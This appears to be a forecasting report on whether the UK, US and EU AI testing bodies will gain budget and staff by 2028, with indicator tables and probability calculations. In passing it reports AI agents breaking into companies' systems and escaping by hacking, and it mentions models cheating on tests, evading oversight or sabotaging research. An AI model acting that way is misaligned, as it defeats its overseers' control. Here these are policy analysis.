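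The best-documented request to resume publishing also relied partly on competition with China. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asks them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", praises its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and argues that open findings help researchers and American developers. Budd wanted the centre to work with the NSA rather than displace it. If the administration accepted only the argument about China, the centre could resume publishing but release nothing about American models.

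The sample excludes one result, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre, because Scale published it. The test would count as catastrophic-risk work, and including it would bring the count to 3 such items out of 14.

### The EU's safety unit and the competitiveness agenda

The safety unit has the clearest catastrophic-risk task of the three bodies. It handles the AI Act's duties on catastrophic risk for the most capable models, and those duties do not include increasing sales of European AI.

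The AI Office, which contains the unit, also promotes adoption and competitiveness, and its parent department runs industrial programmes. The Office and the department both answer to a commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio combines "tech sovereignty" with security and democracy. The Commission publishes no budget for the unit, so forecasters cannot code its budget line.

Competitiveness was also the main argument for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed one that November.

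Yet the delay did not apply to the rules for frontier models. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on a handful of developers, mostly American. A minister who wants to help European industry gains a lot by postponing the high-risk rules and little by weakening the safety unit.

This partly protects the unit from the competitiveness agenda, but only while Europe has few frontier developers. If a European company such as Mistral caught up with the leaders, its government would have a reason to ask for lighter treatment. Pressure from the US government on behalf of American companies could weaken the protection sooner.

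### The three bodies side by side

The table applies the two questions to each kind of evidence. For the reporting line, the questions are about what else the officials in charge are responsible for. For freedom to publish, a body gets the catastrophic-risk code if it publishes findings about leading models wherever the developer is based, and the competitiveness code if it publishes findings only about rivals' models.

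| Evidence | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Catastrophic risk, by ministerial statement | Mixed, with no statute | Catastrophic risk, by law |
| Budget lines | Catastrophic risk | Mixed | Unknown |
| Published work | Catastrophic risk | Mixed | Too little to judge |
| Staff assignments | Catastrophic risk, plus a crime team | Unknown | Catastrophic risk |
| Reporting line | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
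| Freedom to publish | Catastrophic risk, with some results kept private | Competitiveness since June 2026 | Too early to judge |

The centre's budget line gives mixed evidence because the president's fiscal 2027 request would pay for promoting "American values" in AI as well as for tests. UK AISI's reporting line is also mixed, since the institute is moving to the centre of government, next to a taskforce whose job is growth and better public services. Its former parent department no longer exists. Ministers split its responsibilities among three other departments in 2026, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

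A second reader would probably dispute the last row first. UK AISI publishes findings about American models, and Britain has less to lose from those than the United States does. A damaging report on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be a harder test. The reader could also challenge the centre's competitiveness code, because it rests on very few reports and the silence might be due to a classified programme rather than a wish to protect American firms. A reader who gives that explanation more weight would code it as "unknown".

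### Whether security framing protects the work or narrows it

One side of this dispute argues that calling the subject "security" protects work on catastrophic risk, because politicians who would cut funding for "AI safety" will pay for defence against weapons and hackers. The other side argues that the label narrows the work to threats from criminals, terrorists and foreign rivals, and leads governments to neglect the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

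The British case gives the first side some support, since the institute kept its main work after the renaming. But the extra £120 million did not come until 20 months later, after models had broken into other companies' systems. At that point, £295 million of the £415 million for security went to defences rather than testing. Framing AI as a security issue appears to attract money for the whole subject, but a testing body has to compete for its share.

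In the United States, the framing led to new duties before new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's June order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the software vulnerability clearinghouse it has to run.

The same order is the best evidence that security framing can narrow oversight, because under the White House's text a model is a covered frontier model only if it has "advanced cyber capabilities." A model without them would not qualify even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or if it deceived its testers. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, by which it means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

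The US centre's remit is wider than the framework's because it also covers biological and chemical weapons, but its priorities do not include loss of control. Its staff have still studied a related problem, as the article about models that cheat in tests shows.

Britain shows that a government can treat loss of control as a security problem. In October ministers said they would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from emerging AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also describes work by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on responding to incidents involving AI agents, as well as plans to consider near-miss reporting. The institute had earlier opened a £5 million fund for outside research, with grants of up to £200,000 per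 project, according to the UK government. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund's subjects included human oversight of autonomous systems.

These commitments are modest, since ministers have promised only to "explore" changes to the law and £5 million is a twelfth of the institute's yearly budget. But they show that security framing can include loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in helps explain why. An agent escaping by hacking is both a cybersecurity incident and a failure of control, so a security agency has a reason to study it. Security framing is more likely to exclude misbehaviour that breaks no computer defences, such as a model quietly sabotaging the research it is supposed to help with.

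The cases suggest that the word "security" matters less than which officials define it. The American framework is narrow because cyber and intelligence officials wrote it to address the danger they know best. UK AISI already employed people who worked on controlling AI systems, and they continued that work after the institute's name changed.

### Influence or political control

The reported plan to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House has produced a similar disagreement. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the three would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

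People who see this as influence have a reasonable argument. The centre has had no strong patron, and a tester who can speak to the president's advisers may be able to stop a dangerous release, which a report on a NIST web page cannot do. The critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry.

The record since April supports the critics. During roughly the period of co-management, the White House forced out one director, a second resigned, and the centre stopped most of its publishing because officials, including one of its two new managers, told it to. That manager's office also asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the office declined to release key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit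 group, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit. However, the centre has a role in the framework, and the president asked for a larger budget, though Congress has not provided it.

None of this proves that anyone altered a finding. Officials who cared only about cyber defence might also have kept results secret and asked to see new models first. But outsiders can now check very little of the centre's work, less than they once could, so they would not know if the critics' fears came true.

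Moving closer to a head of government does not have to have this effect. UK AISI is also moving towards the prime minister's office, and so far it has gained money and been able to publish findings about leading models. The difference may be that the British government is relocating an institute with a large staff and an established public record, while the American plan would take three senior people out of a small centre that already lacks a permanent director. If they leave to advise the White House and NIST does not replace them, the centre will have fewer people to run tests.

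## Choosing leading indicators and updating on them

Official counts of AI overseers are rare. According to Pisonero Hernández, the public learned in June 2026 that 40 people at the EU AI Office worked on AI safety, after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model led a member of the European Parliament to ask. A forecaster who relies on such answers may go a year without news. Leading indicators, which tend to change before capacity does, can provide evidence in the meantime.

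A leading indicator has to change before capacity does, and much of the news about testing bodies comes too late. The joint report on Kimi K3 showed in July 2026 that Britain and the United States had capable testers, but they had been hired long before. A good indicator is also public, which rules out classified budgets, and hard to produce just for show. Another $5 million for the US centre is a better indicator than a summit declaration, which a minister can sign in an afternoon, because the committee that grants the money usually has to take it from something else. Finally, the indicator should have differed between past cases of growth and past cases of stagnation, and most candidates do badly on this criterion.

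The table ranks ten candidate indicators. Lead time is the gap between the indicator and the arrival of new staff. The lead times are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Rank | Indicator | Source | Lead time | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee spending figures | Appropriations reports; British and EU budget documents | 6 to 18 months | One chamber's offer never becomes law |
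| 2 | Posted technical vacancies | Careers pages | 3 to 12 months | Adverts that only collect names or replace leavers |
| 3 | Permanent leadership | Government announcements | 6 to 12 months | A new head with no new money |
| 4 | Company lobbying for or against funding | Letters, lobbying disclosures | 6 to 18 months | Support that names no sum |
| 5 | Statutory deadlines | Text of the law | 12 to 24 months | The date passes and the posts stay empty |
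| 6 | Serious incidents | Company disclosures, news | 3 to 18 months | The new work goes to another agency |
| 7 | Signed testing agreements | Testing bodies' websites | Up to 12 months | More access, same budget |
| 8 | Legislative mentions | Hearings, draft bills | 12 to 24 months | A sponsor withdraws the amendment |
| 9 | Opinion polls | Pollsters | Unknown | Support that has been high for years |
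| 10 | Summit declarations | Host governments | Unknown | Signing costs nothing |

### Readings at the end of 2026

Spending is a positive sign in Britain, because of the extra £120 million, and an unclear one in the United States, where the House offered the centre much less than the president requested. The American figures also vary by source. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the centre's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million under the president's request, while other documents put the figures at $10 million and $27 million. Forecasters should take both numbers from the same document, because comparing the $28 million with the more familiar $10 million gives growth of 180 per cent, instead of the 155 per cent in the NIST slides.

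The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), is convenient for following NIST's total funding. It normally leaves out earmarks, the local projects that members of Congress add. Earmarks made up $405 million of the $1.25 billion in NIST's research account in fiscal 2026, so including them can make NIST's laboratories look much better funded than they are.

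Vacancies give the weakest of the current readings. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams at the US centre, from cyber to chemistry and biology, and none of them was hiring. In March the centre had invited AI experts to express interest in working there as it expanded, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. It would have been wrong to count that invitation as a sign of growth, at least for the next six months. The September reading could overstate stagnation, because the fiscal year ended that day and Congress had not passed the next year's budget. If all six teams are still not hiring two months after a full-year budget becomes law, that will be much stronger evidence of stagnation.

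Britain's AI Security Institute had eight job listings on 12 October. Four only invited expressions of interest, and the other four were for engineers, researchers and team leaders, including one for the chemical and biological team and one for the red team. By 23 November, a month after ministers announced the extra money, the Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed no technical openings. Even the October count was low. If each post takes three months to fill, four open posts at any time mean about 16 hires a year, while the earlier example of growth from 100 technical staff to 160 required about 42. One advert can lead to several hires, so the true rate may be higher.

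The EU's vacancies are the most encouraging. Its two main enforcement units, for safety and for regulation, had 71 staff in August and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). If the European Commission filled all of them and nobody left, the two units would grow by about 56 per cent. But the Commission made this hiring depend on the 2027 budget and the seven-year budget that starts in 2028. Anyone who starts on a one-year contract in 2027 will need a renewal in 2028, under a budget that governments have not yet agreed. The Commission is also building a database of candidates, but inviting them to sit its tests does not commit it to hiring anyone.

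**Leadership.** The US centre has had only an acting director, NIST head Arvind Raman, since July, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. UK AISI has a director, and it gained a vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its scientific leadership is less settled. The institute's careers page lists a former research director, Yarin Gal, as well as the former chief scientist, and one of October's calls for expressions of interest was for a research director.

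Politis reported that the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate had become chief scientific adviser to the EU's AI Office by August 2026. Applications for what appears to be the same post had closed in December 2024, so the Commission took about a year and a half to fill it.

Company lobbying in the United States is a mildly favourable sign, since OpenAI has backed more money for the centre. The April letter that ARI organised also asked for more money, but on the grounds that it would help maintain "the United States' edge" in AI. If the centre gets money for that reason, it could gain staff without doing more work on catastrophic risk.

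### Why polls say so little about budgets

American voters want more oversight of AI in nearly every poll. In May 2026, 77 per cent of 1,002 registered voters told Fox News (2026) that federal AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. In July, 89 per cent of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky one. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Shawn Patterson Jr., who analysed another survey, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue".

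The exact percentages depend on the wording. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters for an advocacy group, found that 59 per cent supported government safety testing. It also found that 65 per cent preferred compulsory review before release and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. The question about testing included critics' arguments and the question about compulsory review did not, which may explain why compulsory review was, oddly, more popular than testing. A five-point change between two differently worded polls is therefore not worth updating on.

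Voters can also want something without caring about it very much. Since April, no more than 1 per cent of Americans have named the advance of computers and technology as the country's top problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In the AIPI poll, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without making AI a priority themselves. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent in Gallup's measure would be more informative than another poll showing 80 per cent support for rules, because it would suggest that politicians might lose votes by ignoring the subject.

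### Testing the indicators on the record from 2023 to 2026

UK AISI grew from nothing in 2023 to about 90 technical staff in August 2025. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. It could also pay above civil service rates from early on, and it kept the same director until August 2025. It had no statute, and its growth began well before the break-ins of 2026, so neither a law nor a serious incident of that kind was necessary.

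The flat budget was the clearest warning of stagnation at the American centre, CAISI. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Leadership was a poorer indicator at first, because the centre had a permanent director for most of 2024, when its budget was already small, and the departures came later.

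Several other signs in 2024 looked good but led to nothing. A timeline from the EA Crux Project lists a consortium with more than 200 members in February, an international network of institutes in May, and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Three more companies signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements gave the centre models to test but no money to hire testers, and by the end of September it was not hiring.

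Polls were a misleading indicator throughout the period, because they showed majority support for regulating AI while the centre's budget did not change. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites an August 2023 survey in which 56 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

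The EU's AI Office has been slow to hire. The Commission said in May 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Two years later, it had only just passed that number. Empty senior posts and long recruitment procedures were visible well before then, while the hiring plans and the AI Act's deadlines were misleading signals. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the recruits from the latest call will start in 2027, after enforcement has begun.

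Summit declarations failed as an indicator in a different way. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, yet one country's testing body kept growing while the other's stagnated. It is too early to properly test incidents and company lobbying as indicators, because the main examples are from 2026 and their effect on budgets is still uncertain.

Early funding has the best record as a leading indicator, followed by stable leadership. Advertised vacancies rank second in the table mainly because they are close to the outcome in the chain from funding to staff. Nobody has assembled the past copies of careers pages that would show how well vacancies predicted staffing.

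Three cases cannot validate an index built from these signs. Suppose an indicator is pure noise and gives a positive or negative reading at random. It has a one in eight chance of matching all three outcomes. With ten such indicators, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

or 74 per cent. An index would also need a weight for each indicator, and many different sets of weights would fit three outcomes equally well.

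The outcomes are also open to dispute. The AI Office went from nothing to 140 people in about two years, which someone could reasonably code as growth. That coding makes statutory deadlines look like a much better indicator and early leadership vacancies look harmless. The indicators are therefore more useful as separate reasons to adjust a forecast than as parts of a score.

### From a sign to a probability

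A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change a forecast:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if capacity grows / chance of the sign if capacity stagnates

Suppose a forecaster gives the US centre a 25 per cent chance of substantial growth, and the leading indicator is whether at least three of the centre's six teams are hiring by June 2027. The forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of this if the centre grows and a 20 per cent chance if it stagnates, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

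Of 100 possible futures, the centre grows in 25 and stagnates in 75. The sign appears in 15 of the futures with growth and 15 of those with stagnation. If the sign appears, growth and stagnation are equally likely, so the forecast rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Odds give the same result. A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. The sign is three times as likely with growth as with stagnation, so the odds become 3 to 3, or even.

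The absence of the sign is also evidence. The sign is absent in 10 of the futures with growth and 60 of those with stagnation, so if it doesn't appear, the forecast of growth should fall to 10 / 70, or about 14 per cent. If forecasters raise their estimates when signs appear but don't lower them when signs are absent, their forecasts will drift upwards over time.

The three past cases offer some guidance on how large the ratios should be. With the small-sample correction used earlier, an indicator that was present in the British case and absent in the other two has an estimated chance of appearing of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67 per cent, under growth and (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 per cent, under stagnation. The ratio is 2.7. Even an indicator that matched the outcome in all three cases therefore supports a ratio of only about 3, and anything higher needs a separate argument. For polls and summit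 declarations, a ratio close to 1 seems right.

#### Two signs from one event

At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the US centre's work was urgent, and said the centre needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. A forecaster might count the incident as one sign and the statements at the hearing as another. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would rise from 1:3 to 9:3, and the forecast from 25 to 75 per cent.

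That would be a mistake, because a break-in that week would probably come up at the hearing whether or not Congress was going to provide the money. The second ratio has to compare how likely the statements were under growth and under stagnation, *given that the incident had already happened*. If they were equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 50 per cent. If they had a 70 per cent chance under growth and 50 per cent under stagnation, the ratio is 1.4 and the forecast rises to 58 per cent.

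The statements had some value as evidence. Obernolte had already proposed $100 million in June, before the break-in, and Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said at the time that she would have supported it. This is evidence of interest in both parties that does not depend on the incident. It counts as only one piece of evidence, however many times Obernolte repeats the figure.

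Budget news can also be counted more than once. The president's request for the centre appeared in NIST's budget documents, a House briefing and the slides by Gates and Szakal, but all three reflect one decision. Job adverts that follow an appropriation are partly new evidence, since they show that the money has reached the centre, but their likelihood ratio should be smaller than if the adverts were unexpected. It helps to list each sign under the event that caused it and to write down the ratios before the readings come in.

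### What to watch in 2027

The bill to establish the US centre in law will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. A member would then have to reintroduce it, and the committee's unanimous vote in June would not carry over. If the bill passes, the House Science Committee text gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre. Since the centre already exists, the department could meet that deadline by doing little more than renaming it again.

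A larger request from the president for fiscal 2028 would not necessarily be a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Gates and Szakal's slides show that NIST was already preparing for that year's budget in June 2026, before the break-in.

Appointments have no fixed dates. The most informative appointments would be a permanent director for the US centre who stays at least six months, and a research director and chief scientist for UK AISI. Some dates in the calendar are legal deadlines, and others are estimates based on when governments usually act.

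| Date in 2027 | Observation | Reading that favours growth |
|---|---|---|
| January | New US Congress | A new bill for the centre that authorises well over $20 million a year |
| January to March | EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Office evaluates a model itself and does not only request documents |
| 1 February, though often later | President's budget request for fiscal 2028 | At least $27 million for the centre again |
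| 19 March, if Congress extends the stopgap to then | Fiscal 2027 appropriations | More than $15 million for the centre |
| April to June | British spending plans for 2027-28 | At least £100 million for UK AISI, with the original £60 million intact |
| May to July | House and Senate committee figures for fiscal 2028 | Both chambers offer more than they did for fiscal 2027 |
| June | Commission's draft EU budget for 2028 | Additional posts for AI Act enforcement |
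| July or later | British accounts for 2026-27 | UK AISI spent its full £60 million |
| 30 September | US centre's careers page, a year after the last reading | At least three of six teams hiring |
| October or November | British Budget | New money beyond the £120 million |
| November to December | EU budgets for 2028 and for 2028 to 2034 | Money to renew the contracts that began in 2027 |
| 2 December | Postponed EU rules for many high-risk systems begin | The AI Office takes on the extra work without moving staff out of the safety unit |

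## Combining the estimates into a forecast

The more likely answer to each of the five forecasting questions is No, but the bodies could still grow substantially. The US centre could triple its budget, UK AISI could spend £100 million a year and the EU's AI safety unit could reach 70 people without any of the questions resolving Yes.

| Outcome by 31 December 2028 | Chance of Yes | Chance that usable evidence exists |
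|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's real spending doubles | 10% | 90% |
| Congress appropriates $50 million for the US centre | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| The EU safety unit has 80 staff | 20% | 80% |
| A US or UK law lets the government require pre-release testing | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| Most of the US centre's work concerns catastrophic risk | 15% | 60% |

All of these are judgements, and the chance of Yes assumes that the evidence exists.

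### The US centre's fiscal 2029 appropriation

Joe Biden asked Congress for $50 million for the centre for fiscal 2025, according to the background notes to a Manifold prediction market, *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase*. The centre received $10 million that year, the same as in the years before and after. Congress can also ignore requests for cuts. The fiscal 2027 House bill kept $175 million for a manufacturing programme that Trump wanted to end, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

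Two cost estimates help set the size of the scenarios. The think tank IFP calculated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year. Both groups want Congress to spend more, but neither predicted that it would.

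IFP also found that the centre has recently had more money than its appropriation. What IFP describes as a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and brought the centre's total funding to about $15 million a year. The House's offer of up to $15 million for fiscal 2027 would therefore only replace the money that has run out, so the stagnation scenario below extends to $15 million.

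| Scenario | Probability | Fiscal 2029 budget | Chance of at least $50m in this scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 40% | $0 to $15m, most likely $10m | 0% |
| Moderate growth | 45% | $16m to $60m, most likely $27m | 8% |
| Jump after a shock | 15% | $40m to $150m, most likely $85m | 80% |

The probabilities and ranges are judgements. Moderate growth is the most likely scenario because the president and the House have both proposed more than $10 million for fiscal 2027, and members of both parties want to go further. A jump would require an event that frightens Congress and a decision to give the new money to the Commerce Department instead of an intelligence agency. If both happened, lawmakers would probably choose a figure already in circulation, such as IFP's $84 million or Obernolte's $100 million.

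The chance that Congress eventually provides $50 million is

(0.40 × 0) + (0.45 × 0.08) + (0.15 × 0.80) = 0.156

or about 16 per cent. The median budget is roughly $20 million.

Drawing three yearly budget changes independently from the starting table would produce a fivefold rise only a few per cent of the time. The estimate here is several times higher because the centre is tiny, its supporters have named large sums, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. Someone who gives those reasons less weight could reasonably halve the estimate.

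Congress also has to act by the deadline. Its record after presidential elections gave a 29 per cent chance of finishing by 31 December, and recent practice doesn't suggest a higher one. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported that the stopgap for fiscal 2027 became law on 2 September, four weeks before the fiscal year began. The final probability is 0.156 × 0.29 ≈ 0.045, or about 5 per cent. If the deadline were 30 September 2029, with a 90 per cent chance that Congress had passed a full-year act by then, the probability would be 14 per cent.

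#### Changing one assumption at a time

In the next table, raising the probability of the shock scenario lowers the probability of stagnation by the same amount, and vice versa. The last row uses the 90 per cent range for the probability that Congress acts on time, based on one success in five election years. The other ranges are judgements.

| Assumption | Original value | Low and high values | Chance of Yes |
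|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a jump after a shock | 15% | 5% and 30% | 2.2% and 8.0% |
| Chance of $50m under moderate growth | 8% | 2% and 20% | 3.7% and 6.1% |
| Chance of $50m after a shock | 80% | 60% and 95% | 3.7% and 5.2% |
| Congress finishes by 31 December 2028 | 29% | 6% and 58% | 0.9% and 9.0% |

The forecast depends most on whether Congress acts by the deadline. Without the deadline, it depends most on the probability of a shock. Raising that probability from 5 to 30 per cent raises the chance that the centre eventually gets $50 million from 8 to 28 per cent. Although the congressional calendar matters more for getting a good Brier score, watching for a shock is more useful to a forecaster who cares about the centre's capacity.

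### The EU safety unit

Agence Europe reported that the safety unit grew from no staff in mid-2024 to just over 40 people by June 2026, most with technical backgrounds. The staffing equation gives the hiring rate this growth required and the rate the unit would now need, assuming it starts 2027 with 40 people.

| | 10% attrition | 25% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Hires a year, mid-2024 to mid-2026 | 21 | 23 |
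| Hires a year needed in 2027 and 2028 | 25 | 33 |
| Staff at the end of 2028 at the old pace | 72 | 63 |

The safety unit would have to hire 19 to 44 per cent faster than before. The whole AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds in 2024, according to Transformer. The unit alone would need about that many people every year, although some could be lawyers or support staff.

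Even the old pace may be optimistic, since staff counts between June and September 2026 ranged from 36 to just over 40, with no clear growth. On the other hand, the unit built its present team mostly without a permanent head, and it now has one to argue for more staff. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission filled the post in December 2025, after a year and a half.

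The Commission tends to reach its staffing targets, but slowly. In early 2024 it wanted about 100 people for the AI Office, 80 of them from outside the Commission, Euronews reported. The office launched in June 2024 and had passed 100 about a year later, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It took until mid-2026 to pass its later target of 140. If reaching a new target also takes a year and a half to two years, the Commission would have to set a target of 80 for the safety unit by the middle of 2027. It has not yet announced one.

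The 40 or so contract staff due to start in 2027 are the largest uncertainty, because the Commission will divide them between units. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that nearly all of them join the safety unit, in which case the chance of reaching 80 would be about 60 per cent. If the unit gets half or fewer, it would be about 15 per cent. Together these judgements give

(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.90 × 0.15) = 0.195

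or about 20 per cent. If the chance that the safety unit gets nearly all the recruits were 40 per cent instead of 10, the answer would rise to 33 per cent. This assumption matters more than attrition, and the Commission's 2027 staffing plans should settle it.

The news site Forkast put the whole office at roughly 165 people in August 2026, but that figure is probably not a headcount. It equals the old official count of 125 plus the 40 contract posts that the Commission was still advertising. A forecaster who treated it as a headcount would infer that the office had added 25 staff in two months.

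### The other three questions

UK AISI has about a 10 per cent chance of doubling its real spending. The main obstacles are that two-thirds of the new £120 million would have to be spent in 2027-28, and that the institute had no technical vacancies a month after the announcement. If the government published a budget of £140 million for that year, the probability should rise to about 60 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is whether the institute would spend the full budget.

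The chance of a testing law is about 5 per cent, and Britain accounts for slightly more than half of that. Trump, who can veto bills until January 2029, has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk, and his June order disclaims any power to require clearance for a model. British ministers have more freedom to act, but the changes they have offered to explore are to a cybersecurity bill that protects hospitals and utilities. A bill requiring developers to submit models for testing would still have to pass and take effect within two years.

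The forecast for the US centre's aim rests mainly on the centre's record and the case NIST makes for its budget. Between two and four of the 13 items in the earlier sample mainly concerned catastrophic risk, depending on the reader. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies the extra money partly by American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", although it also mentions cyber, chemical and biological threats. These facts support a 15 per cent chance of Yes. Counting mixed items as catastrophic-risk work would raise the chance to about 50 per cent, so the forecast depends more on the question's wording than on anything the centre is likely to do.

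The centre may also publish too little for anyone to judge its aim, and the question is void if it publishes fewer than ten documents in 2028. NIST planned ten evaluation reports for that year with the president's budget increase and four without it. Guidelines and agreements also count, so the centre could reach ten on a smaller budget, but only if officials let it publish again. Multiplying a 60 per cent chance of enough documents by a 15 per cent chance that they would lead to a Yes gives a 9 per cent chance of a recorded Yes.

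### One incident or one race could move all three

The five forecasts are not independent. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 a frontier model plays a central part in an incident that kills people or does billions of dollars of damage. Each of the three forecasts about money and staff below has two estimates, one if such an incident happens and one if it does not.

| Question | With a severe incident | Without one | Overall |
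|---|---|---|---|
| UK spending doubles | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| US centre gets $50m | 12% | 2% | 4.5% |
| EU unit reaches 80 | 38% | 14% | 20% |

Including the possible incident leaves the overall probability of each forecast unchanged but raises the chance that several come true together. The chance that at least two of the three questions resolve Yes is 4.5 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent if the questions were independent. It is about 15 per cent if the incident happens and 1 per cent if it doesn't. An estimate of total capacity across the three systems should therefore have a wider range than one that assumes independence, with a higher chance that little changes and a higher chance that several governments expand their capacity at once.

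The American figure stays low even after a severe incident because the money might go to the NSA or arrive after the deadline. In the EU, legislators can demand more staff within days, but the Commission still has to test, select and appoint them.

All three systems could also change if their governments believe they are losing a race with China or the United States. That belief would probably affect what the bodies do more than how large they are. The Senate Appropriations Committee already presents federal AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". In Brussels, the Commission's leaders have yet to decide whether to tighten regulation when other countries might not follow, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarised. A British government with the same worry could spend its next £120 million on chips.

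This links the centre's budget to its aim. The chance that most of its work concerns catastrophic risk might fall from 15 to 5 per cent if Congress funds it to keep track of Chinese models, or rise to 40 per cent if Congress funds it after a disaster. Someone who learned only that the centre had received $50 million would need to know why before revising the forecast of its aim.

### Forecasts by other people

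The closest published forecast is a Manifold market on whether Congress would increase the centre's appropriation for fiscal 2026 if Trump won the 2024 election. The market's probability was 34 per cent in September 2024, with nine traders, and 30 per cent by April 2025, with 13. Its rules resemble those used here, since an authorisation did not count as an increase and CAISI was treated as the centre's successor (a rule Manifold added in June 2025). FedScoop reported that Congress kept the appropriation at $10 million, so the outcome under those rules was No.

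A 30 per cent forecast of an event that doesn't happen has a good Brier score, 0.09, but one result from 13 traders using play money is little evidence of the traders' skill. Still, they gave *any* increase in one year a 30 per cent chance, while the scenarios above give a fivefold increase in three years a 16 per cent chance. The models that alarmed officials in 2026 justify some of the optimism in the scenarios, but the comparison suggests that 16 per cent is more likely too high than too low.

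The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included a question on whether the US government would pass a law before 1 January 2026 that placed substantive rules on AI systems or their development, or that allowed an agency to do so. With 26 days left, the consensus was 1 per cent. This is a poor basis for estimating the chance of such a law between early December 2026 and the end of 2028. That period is 29 times as long, so a constant daily chance would turn 1 per cent into 25 per cent. But forecasters could see in December 2025 that no such bill was close to passing, and 1 per cent may be how they express "almost certainly not". Rounding alone also makes a large difference, since a true figure of 0.5 per cent would become 14 per cent and 1.5 per cent would become 36 per cent.

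RAND's question was also broader, because a law could regulate AI without requiring anyone to submit a model for testing. The 2026 forecasting contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten included an even broader question, about whether the United States would enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026". An executive order could satisfy that question but not the one about a testing law, so a high forecast in the contest would not justify raising the 5 per cent.

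### If AI advances faster than budgets

Faster AI progress makes governments more likely to expand their capacity, but it also makes the added capacity less useful. If it doubled the chance of a severe incident to 50 per cent, the table of incidents would imply a 15 per cent chance that British spending doubles, a 7 per cent chance for the US centre's $50 million and a 26 per cent chance for the EU unit. The changes are modest because governments would have no more time to hire.

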